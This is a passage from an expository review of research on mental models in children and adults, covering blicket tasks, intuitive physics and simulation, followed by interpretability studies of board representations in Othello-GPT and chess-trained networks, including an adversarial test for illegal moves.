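Other experiments give the Bayesian account less support. The original experiment compared children's judgments of B after A worked alone with their judgments after A failed alone. B becomes less likely to work in the first case and certain to work in the second, so the rise to certainty could explain the whole difference. McCormack, Butterfill and colleagues (2009) tested for the fall separately by comparing B with a block whose partner was never shown alone. Five- and six-year-olds passed this stricter test, but four-year-olds did not. Benton, Kamper and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw the associative baby out with the Bayesian bathwater*, made the task harder by starting with three blocks at once. Five- and six-year-olds still revised their judgments of the untested blocks when the task was otherwise simple, but not when they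 had more to keep track of. A simple model of association fitted their answers better than a Bayesian one. Each extra block doubles the number of possibilities that a Bayesian learner must consider, whereas a learner who relies on association has only one more number to track. Young children may use something like Bayes' rule for very small problems and association for larger ones.

### Rules about rules

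The calculation assumes that one blicket is enough to start the machine. This is an example of what Gopnik calls an overhypothesis, a general assumption that limits which particular explanations a learner considers. In *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults* (2014), Lucas, Bridgers, Griffiths and Gopnik tested whether people can learn a different overhypothesis from a few examples.

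In one experiment, some four- and five-year-olds and some adults saw a machine that needed two "blickets", the blocks that activate it, at once. No block started it alone, and only one pair did. Everyone then saw new blocks. Block D failed alone three times, block E failed once, and D and F together started the machine. If one blicket is enough, only F is a blicket, but if the machine needs two, D and F both are. Children who had seen the two-blicket machine tended to say that D was a blicket. Adults who had seen the same evidence were much more likely to keep to the one-blicket rule and choose only F.

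The result is consistent with Bayesian learning. Adults have seen thousands of switches and buttons that each work on their own, so a Bayesian learner with their experience should also need more evidence to accept an unusual rule. The adults' assumption helps them when the machine follows the usual rule. The children applied a new rule to blocks they had never seen, so they had learned more than which blocks worked. This is good evidence for the fifth criterion, carrying a model over to new cases. Gopnik reports that children from low-income families in Peru and the United States do as well on such tasks as the middle-class American children who usually take part. AI researchers have since given versions of the blicket task to language models.

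### Surprise and play

In most blicket experiments, an adult chooses the evidence. Gopnik recalls saying during the first ones that computers had a big advantage over children because they weren't constantly trying to grab the blocks. She and others later saw the grabbing as part of how children learn.

Stahl and Feigenson (2015), in *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, tested 110 infants aged 11 months. Some watched a toy apparently roll through a solid wall, while others saw the wall stop it. When given the choice of that toy or a new one, infants who had seen the impossible event spent more time playing with the first toy, but those who had seen the possible event did not. In a further experiment, infants who had seen a toy apparently pass through a wall tended to bang it, and those who had seen a toy apparently hover without support tended to drop it.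 Surprised infants were also better at learning what sound the toy made.

The infants' actions matched the particular expectation that had failed, which makes it harder to dismiss infants' long looks at impossible events as a mere response to visual change. Perez and Feigenson (2022), in *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations*, found that infants lost their extra interest in the toy if they saw an explanation, such as a hole in the wall. If the infants had only been generally excited, seeing an explanation should not have removed that interest so easily.

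Older children explore more when evidence is ambiguous, even if nothing surprising has happened. In *Serious fun* (2007), Schulz and Bonawitz showed preschoolers, mostly four- and five-year-olds, a box with two levers and two toys that popped up. In one condition the child and the experimenter always pressed the levers at the same time, so the child could not tell which lever raised which toy. In others they pressed the levers separately. The experimenter then brought out a new box and let the child play. Children who had seen the levers work separately mostly played with the new box, as children usually do, while those who had seen them pressed together spent more time with the old one.

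Whether an event surprises a child depends on what the child already believes. In *Children balance theories and evidence in exploration, explanation, and learning*, Bonawitz, van Schijndel and colleagues (2012) used lopsided blocks that children could try to balance on a post. Children of nearly seven typically thought a block balances at its middle, while slightly older ones, at about seven and a half, knew it balances nearer its heavy end. The experimenters showed both groups a block balanced at one of these two points, sometimes using a hidden magnet. Each group played more with the block when it had violated their theory, and otherwise preferred a new toy. Five-year-olds with no theory of balance preferred the new toy in both cases.

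In follow-up experiments, when a block didn't balance where children's theory predicted, those who found a hidden magnet used it to explain the result and kept their theory. When there was no magnet, children were more likely to change their predictions. Both responses are reasonable, since a hidden magnet does explain the unexpected result. Children of three and a half find it harder to learn from evidence that conflicts with their beliefs, but *Teaching three-and-a-half-year-olds to revise their beliefs given ambiguous evidence* reports that training in statistical reasoning helped them do so.

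### Control as a reward

Children keep varying what they do even after they have found something that works. A machine that learns only to collect rewards would have little reason to do this. Designers can also reward it for novelty, but then it may get stuck watching television static, which is always new. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, propose that children try to maximize empowerment, a quantity that researchers had already used in reinforcement learning. Empowerment measures how much information an agent's actions carry about their outcomes. This is the amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty (*H*) about the outcome: *H*(outcome) − *H*(outcome | action).

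Yiu and colleagues tested the idea with three pretend machines that turned one star into another. The first gave the same size of star whichever slot was used. On the second, the big, medium and small slots gave big, medium and small stars. The third gave stars of random sizes. If someone uses the three slots equally often, the second machine scores log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The other two score zero, the first because its outcome never varies and the third because its outcome doesn't depend on the slot.

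Eighty children aged 5 to 10 and 120 adults watched the machines work. The experimenters then added an extra-small slot to each machine and asked for an extra-small star. The correct slot was on the second machine, and 46% of the children and 81% of the adults chose it, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three new slots. The second machine was also the most popular one to keep for work, chosen by 49% of children and 75% of adults. In a second study, 66 children and 60 adults used machines that let them control either size or brightness while the other varied at random. Most of the children picked the right machine for making things bigger or brighter.

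The results show that children notice which outcomes they can control and use this to choose their actions. They are weaker evidence that control is itself a reward. When children chose which of the three machines to keep for play, where a wish for control should show most clearly, they divided about evenly. Evidence from infants fits the idea better. Yiu and colleagues note that three-month-old babies who can move a mobile by kicking will alternate between kicking and lying still. They see less movement this way, but they learn more about what their kicks do.

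Yiu and colleagues also argue that children first understand causes through actions. If two-year-olds see a hand push a toy car into a block and a light come on, they will push the car into the block themselves to get the light. If the car moves by itself, they learn to expect the light and look towards it, but they don't push the car to turn on the light until about the age of four.

### Do children really experiment?

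Children are poor at designing experiments. To find out whether a ball's surface affects how far it rolls, one should change only the surface, but children seldom control variables in this way without help. Klahr and Nigam (2004), in *The equivalence of learning paths in early science instruction*, studied 104 eight- to ten-year-olds who could not yet do this reliably. The children compared balls rolling down ramps that differed in slope, surface and length of run. After explicit teaching, 77% of one group designed at least three sound comparisons out of four, compared with 23% of a second group, who had explored the ramps without such teaching. The psychologist Deanna Kuhn has found that many adults also have trouble separating their theories from the evidence for them.

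Researchers who see children as scientists reply that preschoolers do isolate causes when the problem is small and they have something to learn. In *Where science starts* (2011), Cook, Goodman and Schulz gave a machine and beads that snapped together in pairs to children aged about four and a half. Children who had seen that only some beads started the machine often pulled a pair apart and tried each bead separately, while those who had seen every bead start it rarely tested beads one at a time. In a second experiment, with pairs that would not come apart, some children turned a pair on its end so that only one bead touched the machine.

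The reply shows that young children can isolate a cause, but not that they investigate as scientists do. The bead task had two possible causes, while the ramp task had four and required children to plan a comparison rather than try one thing after another. Children who play with a confusing box for a long time can also separate two causes by luck. Theory theory requires only the simpler ability to isolate a cause, because children can revise a theory using informative evidence without having a general method for producing it.

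### When the concepts themselves change

Children can work out which block is a blicket in a minute, but some revisions take them years. In *Conceptual Change in Childhood* (1985), Carey argued that children sometimes have to replace the concepts they use to express their beliefs. She taught people of different ages about an unfamiliar internal organ and asked what else had one. Four-year-olds who were told that people have the organ readily said that other animals have it too, especially those most like people. Those told that dogs have it were much less likely to say that other animals, or even people, do. By about age ten, children generalised from dogs nearly as well as from people. Carey concluded that young children understand animals by comparing them with people, and only later develop a biology in which people are one animal among many.

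The starting point may depend on experience. *Anthropocentrism is not the first step in children's reasoning about the natural world* (Herrmann, Waxman and Medin, 2010) found that five-year-olds in an American city showed the human-centred pattern but three-year-olds did not. The younger children may not yet have learned to treat people as the standard, perhaps because they had heard fewer stories about talking animals. This complicates the sequence but does not undermine the claim that children reorganise what they know about living things.

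Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985) found that young children have a single concept of heaviness, while adults distinguish weight from density. Many children also think that a small enough piece of polystyrene weighs nothing. A child cannot correct this understanding by changing how confident she is in a belief about density, because she does not yet have a concept of density.

Bayes' rule explains how children choose between theories better than it explains how they think of new ones. The blicket calculation, for example, starts from a complete list of possibilities and only shifts probability among them. Even with familiar concepts, the list soon becomes too long to manage, because three variables allow 25 causal diagrams without loops and five allow 29,281. Children may test a few possibilities at a time, but Gopnik (2024), in *Causal Learning*, still describes this search as an open problem.

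The most detailed picture of the steps in between comes from children's ideas about the Earth. For *Mental models of the earth*, Vosniadou and Brewer (1992) interviewed 60 American children in the first, third and fifth grades, aged about 6 to 11. Many said that the Earth was round, but when asked what would happen to someone who walked in a straight line for many days, and whether the Earth had an edge, some of these children said that a person could fall off it. Vosniadou and Brewer tried to work out a single model for each child that fitted all of that child's answers and drawings.

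| Model of the Earth | First grade | Third grade | Fifth grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat rectangle or disc | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two Earths: flat ground, and a round planet in the sky | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Hollow ball with people on flat ground inside | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Ball flattened where people live | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Sphere | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| No consistent model | 7 | 2 | 2 |

They could do this for 49 of the 60 children. They explained the odd models in the middle rows as attempts to reconcile what adults say with children's belief since infancy that the ground is flat and unsupported things fall. A child who thinks people live inside a hollow ball can accept that the Earth is round without anyone falling off the bottom. To accept that people live all around the outside, she has to give up the idea that "down" is the same direction everywhere. Later researchers have questioned whether children hold such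 models or make them up in answer to puzzling questions. If Vosniadou and Brewer are right, children can keep a mistaken assumption for years by changing other parts of the model around it, much as children who found a magnet kept their theory of balance.

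## How general and coherent are human mental models?

The dispute over whether children hold models of the Earth is part of a wider one about how coherent anyone's everyday knowledge is. Theory theorists expect it to be coherent, with a few general ideas explaining most of what a person says about a subject. The education researcher Andrea diSessa argues instead for "knowledge in pieces", in which intuitive physics consists of hundreds or thousands of small explanatory ideas, such as that more effort brings more result. Each situation triggers only some of these ideas. If he is right, people's intuitive physics has a lot in common with the bags of heuristics that sceptics expect to find in neural networks.

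### Theories or pieces?

The two sides have asked the same kind of people the same questions and got different results. In 2002 Ioannides and Vosniadou put 27 questions about force and motion to 105 children and teenagers, from kindergarten to high school. Almost 90% of them consistently used one of a very small set of meanings of "force". diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly (2004), in *Coherence versus fragmentation in the development of the concept of force*, followed the same design closely and could not confirm this. When they added new situations, students changed their answers in response to features that Ioannides and Vosniadou had ignored. The changes were systematic, so the students weren't guessing, but no single meaning of "force" explained them. Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring sources of variation in studies of knowledge structure coherence*, report that students' consistency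 varies substantially across this series of international studies, so perhaps neither result holds for students in general.

diSessa and colleagues also describe a simple test of coherence by Michael Ranney. He asked people to predict the path of a pendulum bob that comes loose in mid-swing, and the path of a trapeze artist who lets go in mid-swing. The physics is the same, but only 20% of people gave matching predictions. Even when people said that the two situations were fundamentally similar, only 31% of the paths they drew matched. GPT-4's trouble when "ball" and "box" became "sphere" and "cube" looks less peculiar beside this, although Ranney changed the objects and not just the words.

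### The Earth questions

Whether children appear to hold naive models of the Earth depends on how researchers question them. Nobes, Moore and colleagues (2003), in *Children's understanding of the earth in a multicultural community*, asked 167 children aged 4 to 8 to choose among plastic models and to answer questions with a fixed set of answers. The children had either the scientific picture or disconnected bits of it, and there was little sign that they believed the Earth was flat or hollow. Panagiotaki, Nobes and Banerjee (2006), in *Children's representations of the earth*, compared methods among 59 six-year-olds. Open questions like Vosniadou's produced answers that looked like naive models, while other methods produced disconnected bits of knowledge.

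Vosniadou's side replied that a child can recognise the right answer in a list, or the right shape on a table, without understanding it. They argued that a child who has to draw the Earth and explain where people live must work out an answer. Baldy, who criticises both sides, makes the same objection to fixed-choice and recognition tasks.

Panagiotaki and colleagues answered this objection in 2009 by keeping the open questions and the drawing task but changing the wording. They asked six- and seven-year-olds to imagine looking at the Earth from a spaceship before saying what shape it was. On four comparable questions, these children averaged 3.25 scientific answers, compared with 1.93 for children who heard the original wording. The spaceship may have helped by reminding children of photographs of the Earth, which show its shape but not how people stand on the underside.

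In *Astronomers' representations of the earth and day / night cycle*, Nobes, Frède and Panagiotaki (2022) then gave the original test to 44 astronomers and astronomy students at French observatories. When asked where people live, more of them chose "only on the top of the earth" than "all around". Twenty-four called the Earth a flattened ball, which is accurate but counts as unscientific under the coding scheme. Even when scored on their most scientific answers, only 18 of the 42 who completed the drawings were classified as having a scientific model. One participant warned that anyone using the questionnaire would "deduce completely erroneous ideas about children's answers".

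This seriously undermines the test, but it doesn't explain away all of Vosniadou and Brewer's results. Every astronomer who missed the scientific category was classed as "mixed", and none was classed as believing in a flat, hollow or double Earth, whereas 26 of the 60 American children had fitted one of the odd models. So confusing questions can make an expert's answers look inconsistent without making them fit an odd model. However, when Frède and colleagues repeated the children's test in 2011, they found the odd models again with the original coding, but not when they checked statistically whether each child's answers were consistent. Some children probably do hold such models, though fewer than the 1992 interviews suggested.

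### Curved tubes

Adults make errors about much simpler things. In 1980, the psychologist Michael McCloskey and his colleagues showed college students drawings of curved tubes lying flat, seen from above, and asked them to draw the path of a ball after it shoots out of each tube. The ball goes straight, because nothing pushes it sideways once it leaves the tube. But about a third of the students drew a curved path for a C-shaped tube, and about half did so for a spiral one.

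McCloskey thought that people hold a coherent but mistaken theory, much like one that medieval scholars held. In this theory, setting an object in motion gives it an internal force, or impetus, which keeps it moving and gradually fades. A ball leaving a curved tube would have a curved impetus. Ranney's result is hard to reconcile with this theory, which should predict the same path for a bob and an acrobat. In a 1992 experiment that diSessa and colleagues describe, students' predictions varied with the context but their explanations stayed fairly consistent, which may explain why the theory seemed so plausible. Perhaps people use something like an impetus theory to explain motion and something else to predict it.

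People's errors also depend on how a problem is presented. Kaiser, Proffitt and colleagues (1992), in *Influence of animation on dynamical judgments*, found that people have accurate intuitions about simple motions when they see them happen rather than in a still diagram. *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* similarly contrasts people's skill at stacking dishes in a drying rack with their difficulty explaining how gravity works in basic situations. Someone may therefore have a good model of falling objects that a pencil-and-paper test does not detect.

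### Pulleys and zippers

In studies that began in the early 1990s, Mary Hegarty examined how people run a mental model of a pulley system. She showed people a diagram of the system and a statement about how one part would move when someone pulled the rope. People took longer to judge parts further along the chain of causes. They looked at the part described and the parts before it in the chain, and much less at the parts after it. Hegarty concluded that people mentally animate a machine piece by piece, working out each part's motion from that of the part before it. People with good and poor spatial ability broke the problem down in the same way.

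People don't always picture motion when they reason about machines. *Understanding the link between spatial skills and mechanical reasoning* (Munoz Rubke et al., 2025) describes mechanical reasoning as a mixture of simulation, beliefs and shortcuts. For instance, someone who knows that two pulleys joined by an uncrossed belt always turn the same way can tell which way the second pulley turns without picturing the belt.

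People are also poor judges of which mechanisms they understand. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated this in 2002. They taught people a seven-point scale of understanding and had them rate how well they knew how 48 things worked, such as a zipper and a can opener. After writing step-by-step causal explanations of four of these things, participants rated their understanding of them lower than before. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

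*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* proposes that people overestimate how well they understand a device because they confuse knowing how to operate it with knowing how its parts work. But Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that people's ratings of how well they understand something, such as a zipper, also drop after they try to explain something unrelated. The drop therefore can't come only from discovering a gap in their knowledge of zippers. Under either explanation, people's feeling that they have a mental model is weak evidence that they do.

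### A physics engine in the head

*Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013) makes the most ambitious claim about human models of the physical world, which is that people have something like a video game's physics engine in their heads. In this account, a person judges whether a tower of blocks will fall by forming a rough picture of where the blocks are, simulating the physics several times from slightly different starting positions, and counting how often the tower falls. The starting positions vary because nobody sees exactly where each block is.

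Such a process can be inaccurate, but it can't make two events together more likely than either one alone. If a ball lands on the grass in four simulations out of ten, it can't both be hit and land on the grass in more than four. *Broken Physics* (Ludwin-Peery et al., 2020) tested whether people's judgments follow this rule. Sixty people watched clips in which a pink sphere dropped towards a hole in a field while a cannonball flew towards its path. The clips stopped before the two could meet. On average, people gave the sphere a 37.4% chance of ending up on the grass. When they saw the same scenes again, they gave a 44.7% chance that the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would then end up on the grass.

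Psychologists call this a conjunction error. In a second experiment, 180 more people each saw one of three wordings of the question, one of which asked how likely it was that "both will happen". The error was about as large with each wording, which makes it less likely that people had misread the question. A third experiment, with 100 people, found gaps of about 10 percentage points for two balls flying towards a bucket, 4 for a ball that could bounce off a backstop, and 5 for still pictures of block towers. *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* reports that people did not make the error with some other kinds of scene.

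Defenders of simulation replied that people leave things out. In *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning* (2022), Bass, Smith and colleagues suggest that someone who hears a question about the sphere alone sometimes doesn't simulate the cannonball. If *s* is the probability of including it, then:

judged chance of grass = *s* × (chance with the cannonball) + (1 − *s*) × (chance without it)

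Suppose the sphere is directly above the hole, the cannonball has an 80% chance of hitting the sphere, and a hit has a 90% chance of knocking it onto the grass. The chance that the cannonball hits the sphere and the sphere lands on the grass is then 72%. Without the cannonball, the sphere always falls in the hole. If people simulate the cannonball 87% of the time, the value that best fitted the data, they will estimate the chance that the sphere lands on the grass as 0.87 × 72%, or about 63%. The question about both events mentions the cannonball, so everyone simulates it and answers 72%.

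Bass and colleagues tested 60 people on 15 scenes, and the predicted gaps correlated at 0.91 with the real ones. People made conjunction errors in scenes like the original ones but, as the model predicts, not across the whole set. The model failed to predict some errors that people made when the sphere started on the cannonball's side of the hole. A bigger limitation is that the equation takes people's ratings of the separate chances as inputs, so it would work just as well if they had reached those ratings by rules of thumb. The study therefore shows that conjunction errors are compatible with simulation, but it doesn't show that people simulate.

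More recent experiments give better evidence that people simulate motion, and show how little they simulate at once. In *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination*, Balaban and Ullman (2025) asked people to watch bouncing balls vanish and then imagine the rest of their motion. Across nine experiments with 313 people, participants did well with one ball, but with two their answers fitted a model that moves one ball at a time. Paying people for accuracy made no difference, while people who could see both balls until they landed did much better, according to Harvard Gazette's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* (2025). Ullman said that when he imagines a tower collapsing, "It doesn't feel limited." A limit of about one object fits Hegarty's finding that people work through pulley systems piece by piece, but is hard to reconcile with the idea that people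 simulate a whole tower at once.

*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to simulate a cluttered scene with little capacity. Its model of a ball falling through obstacles starts with only the ball and the floor. The model moves the ball a step, checks the area around it, adds any obstacle it finds there, and gradually forgets obstacles the ball has passed. When 220 people predicted where such a ball would land, the model's contents correlated at 0.87 with how well they later remembered each obstacle.

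A rival model, in which people represent only the objects that matter to the answer, did nearly as well. Chen and colleagues therefore designed scenes with obstacles that the ball would hit but that would not change which of five zones it landed in. People remembered these obstacles well. The just-in-time model's predictions were strongly correlated with people's memory in these scenes (0.84), while the rival's were negatively correlated with it (−0.65). This suggests that people imagined the ball's path, since they would otherwise have had little reason to remember obstacles that didn't affect the answer. But the experiment tested only scenes that stayed in view while people made their predictions, and in which only the ball moved. *Modeling The Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning* (2026) cites recent evidence that people blend simulation with more abstract reasoning,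 depending on the task.

Researchers have also begun to look for the model in the brain. *A Unified World Model in Human Posterior Parietal Cortex* (Bougou, Pramod and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from electrodes in two people with paralysis. Cells in the upper parietal lobe responded more when the participants judged which way a tower would fall than when they judged its colours. In one participant, a decoder trained on rolling objects could predict, 300 milliseconds before contact, whether a thrown object would hit its target. The same cell population also carried information about which hand action the participant intended. A decoder is a probe, so its success doesn't show that the person's predictions depend on the activity it reads.

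### People against the six criteria

People meet each of the six criteria somewhere, and fail each of them somewhere else.

| Criterion | Where people do well | Where they do badly |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks states | A handful of moving objects in view | Two moving balls out of view |
| Captures changes | Simple motion that they watch | Paths drawn from a still diagram |
| Answers "what if" questions | Small causal systems, such as a blicket detector | Descriptions that leave many possibilities open |
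| Gets used | Eleven-month-olds who test a toy that seemed to float | Two-year-olds who search for a ball behind the wrong door |
| Carries over | Children who apply a two-blicket rule to new blocks | Adults who move from a pendulum to a trapeze |
| Gets revised | Children who see a block balance in the wrong place and find no magnet | Students who still draw curved paths after physics lessons |

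People succeed mostly with few objects, things in plain view or a system they can handle. Beyond that, adults rely more on rules of thumb and on whatever the wording brings to mind. People therefore achieve coherence in some domains, often with teaching, and a machine that lacks it in others may be no worse than they are. Testing this requires giving people and machines the same questions in the same words. Nobes and colleagues gave astronomers and children the same questions, and learned as much about the questions as about the people.

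## What is inside networks trained on a small, fully known world?

Researchers who study people's models of the physical world often disagree about what counts as a good answer, as they did over the Earth questions. Board games avoid this problem because a short program can work out the exact position after any list of moves, and researchers can compare a network's activations with that position. They also control everything the network learns from. If they train it only on lists of moves and never show it a board, any representation of the board inside it must come from those lists.

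Much of this work uses Othello, a game for two players, Black and White, on an 8 × 8 board. It starts with two black and two white discs on the four central squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A move can change discs several squares away, and a disc may change colour many times, so working out who holds a given square from a list of moves takes some work.

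### Finding a board in Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games in which a program had chosen legal moves at random. The network's vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The input included no statement that there was a board, that C4 is next to D4 or that two players take turns. After the network was trained to predict the next move, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

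There are far too many possible games to memorise. To check that the network wasn't relying on sequences it had seen, Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that never opened with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of possible games from the training set, but the error rate rose only to 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got less than 80% of the squares right at every layer, while non-linear probes, which were small neural networks, got about 98% right at the best layer.

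To test whether the network used this board, they changed its activations partway through the computation until the probe's output changed for one square. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed as errors. The original predictions averaged 2.68 errors, and those made after the intervention averaged 0.12. The method worked equally well on 1,000 altered boards that no legal game could produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

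The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023), by Kenneth Li, explains the result with a story about a crow. Outside a window, the crow hears two people calling out their Othello moves and starts calling out legal moves itself. One player finds birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like the current position. When the other player rearranges the seeds, the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. It would then be hard to argue that the crow had learned only which calls tend to follow which.

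### "Mine" and "yours"

Mitchell was not convinced at first. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, she objects that the non-linear probe might itself have computed the board from a compressed copy of the move list. Li and colleagues had a partial answer, because the same kind of probe got about 26% of the squares wrong on an untrained network. But training might have made the move list easier to decode.

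Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg answered the objection in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) by changing the labels. They labeled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes trained on these labels at layer 7 classified 99.5% of the squares correctly, compared with about 74% for linear probes trained on black and white.

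The first three moves of one game show why the labels matter. At the start, D4 and E5 are black, and E4 and D5 are white. Black plays E3, which traps the disc on E4 and turns it black. White plays D3, which turns D4 white. Black plays C4, which turns D4 black again.

| After the move | Next to play | Colour of D4 | D4 for the next player | Colour of E4 | E4 for the next player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
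| E3 (Black) | White | Black | Yours | Black | Yours |
| D3 (White) | Black | White | Yours | Black | Mine |
| C4 (Black) | White | Black | Yours | Black | Yours |

D4 changes colour twice but is "yours" throughout, while E4 stays black but switches between "yours" and "mine". If the network stores *m* = +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and *t* is +1 when Black plays next and −1 when White does, then a disc's colour is *t* × *m*, where +1 means black and −1 means white.

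A linear probe can't compute this product, because it can only form a weighted sum such as *at* + *bm* + *c*. To detect black discs, the sum would have to be positive when *t* and *m* are both +1 and when they are both −1. The sums for those two cases add up to 2*c*, so *c* would have to be positive. But the sum would also have to be negative in the two cases where *t* and *m* differ, and those sums also add up to 2*c*, so *c* would have to be negative. A non-linear probe can compute the product. Mitchell was therefore probably right that the original probe did some of the computation, but it may have done only this small last step.

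Nanda and colleagues could also alter the board more simply, by adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc. Mitchell writes that the result made her rethink her position, and that it impressed her even more after she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) confirmed that the new labels work, and found that a linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer version of Othello-GPT.

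### Many local rules

These experiments established that Othello-GPT has a board and uses it, but not how it works out what is on the board. In mid-2024, a group of student researchers in a training programme that Nanda had created looked into this. As Mitchell describes their report, they found many independent rules, each of which covers a small part of the board. One neuron, for example, represents this rule:

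*If A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours".*

The rule makes sense if the player on A4 has just trapped the discs on B4 and C4 against a disc on D4. All three then belong to that player, who is the opponent of whoever moves next. But the rule doesn't depend on who held B4 and C4, or on whether there is a disc on D4 at all. If the move to A4 trapped discs along a diagonal instead, the row might not change, and other rules would have to outweigh this one's wrong answer. The students conjectured that the network has no short general procedure for updating the board, and updates it correctly by adding up many such heuristics.

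In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search for rules by trying to predict each neuron's activity with a decision tree. This is a flow chart, and here each prediction took at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. The trees worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. Many of these neurons detect that a particular move is legal along a particular line. When Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons for one line, the move's probability fell by 5.7 percentage points in positions where that line made it legal, and by 3.1 points where another line did. The neurons therefore seem to do what the trees describe, but the network must also have other ways of reaching the same prediction.

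The neurons that detect legal moves are weaker evidence against a world model than the A4 rule is. A move to an empty square is legal in Othello if it traps discs along at least one line, so a complete list of such lines for every square would be a correct, though very long, statement of the rules. The A4 rule, by contrast, is a guess that is right often enough to be useful.

The network's limited depth may partly explain why it relies on such guesses. A person following the game can update the board after each move, in up to 60 sequential steps. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about 60 layers to do the same, but Othello-GPT has only eight. It has to work out the effects of dozens of moves largely in parallel, and many quick local checks may be a reasonable way to do that.

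The network's representation of the board is more orderly than the process that computes it. An ordinary linear probe treats the board as 192 unrelated facts, one for each of three possible states of 64 squares. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) trained a probe that learns one code for each square and one for each state, and combines them. This probe was still 99% accurate with 57.5% as many parameters. Most of the reduction is automatic, since a square that is neither empty nor "mine" must be "yours". The arrangement of the codes is better evidence of structure. When Lee and colleagues plotted the codes for the squares, the rows and columns of the board were visible, although nobody had given the network or the probe any information about which squares were neighbours.

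Whether Othello-GPT has a world model therefore depends on the definition. It easily meets the loose definition that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed in 2025. Mitchell's definition also requires the model to be compressed, and the rules Othello-GPT uses to compute the board don't seem to be. They are more like people's intuitive physics, which diSessa described as knowledge in pieces.

### Could it play on a 10 × 10 board?

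Mitchell suggests that a network that relies on local heuristics could not easily adapt to Othello on a 10 × 10 board. A person who knows the game could start playing at once, because the rule about trapping discs applies to a board of any size. Othello-GPT has no tokens for the 36 extra squares, so it could not receive moves on them as input.

The missing tokens make this an unfair test of what the network has learned. A fairer test would add the tokens, train the network on some games on the larger board, and compare its progress with that of a network starting from scratch. If Othello-GPT works mainly by rules like the one about A4, it should have little advantage on the new squares, because each rule applies only to particular squares. An abstract rule about trapping discs should help on the new squares as well as the old ones.

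In the closest existing experiment, the researchers renamed the squares but kept the board the same size. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained one network on 20 million games of ordinary Othello and 20 million games with the same rules but scrambled tokens, so the token for one square in the first version stood for a different square in the second. The network's codes for the two boards looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical. A single rotation of one set of codes raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random codes rotated to match. Chawla and colleagues then took activations from an ordinary game, rotated them partway through the network, and got nearly perfect predictions for the scrambled game.

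They also trained networks on pairs of games with different rules, such as ordinary Othello and a version in which trapped discs disappear. A probe trained on one game could alter the network's representation of the board in the other almost as well as that game's own probe. The representation is thus not tied to one set of tokens or rules, which makes it more abstract than the A4 rule would suggest. But each network had seen millions of examples of both games, so the experiment doesn't show that the network could adapt to a game it had never seen.

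### Other networks and other games

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral, on Othello games. When trained on the full set of random games, each model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When there were few games to learn from, models that had already been trained on ordinary text often did worse than copies trained only on Othello.

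Yuan and Søgaard also compared the models' internal representations and found them 69% to 97% similar after alignment. They consider this stronger evidence of a shared world model than the earlier probes. But the models in this comparison were trained on only 20,000 games, and 24% to 38% of their moves in the random games were illegal, so what they shared was not an accurate representation of the board. Networks trained on the same lists of moves could also become similar by learning the same heuristics.

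Another of their tests is evidence against an accurate internal board. When they had the fully trained models produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. A network that could update its board with its own first move should be almost as accurate on the second.

Researchers have found similar representations in networks trained on chess games and simple mazes. Mitchell notes that heuristics might also explain these networks' abilities. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 networks on lists of chess moves and searched for legal games in which each network would make an illegal move. This is a much harsher test than counting legal moves in ordinary games.

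In the most effective attack, a program plays White and the network plays Black. At each turn, the program chooses the legal move after which the network assigns the highest probability to some illegal reply. Networks trained on the largest sets of games made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary tests. But those trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in at least 97% of the 1,000 games they played against this program.

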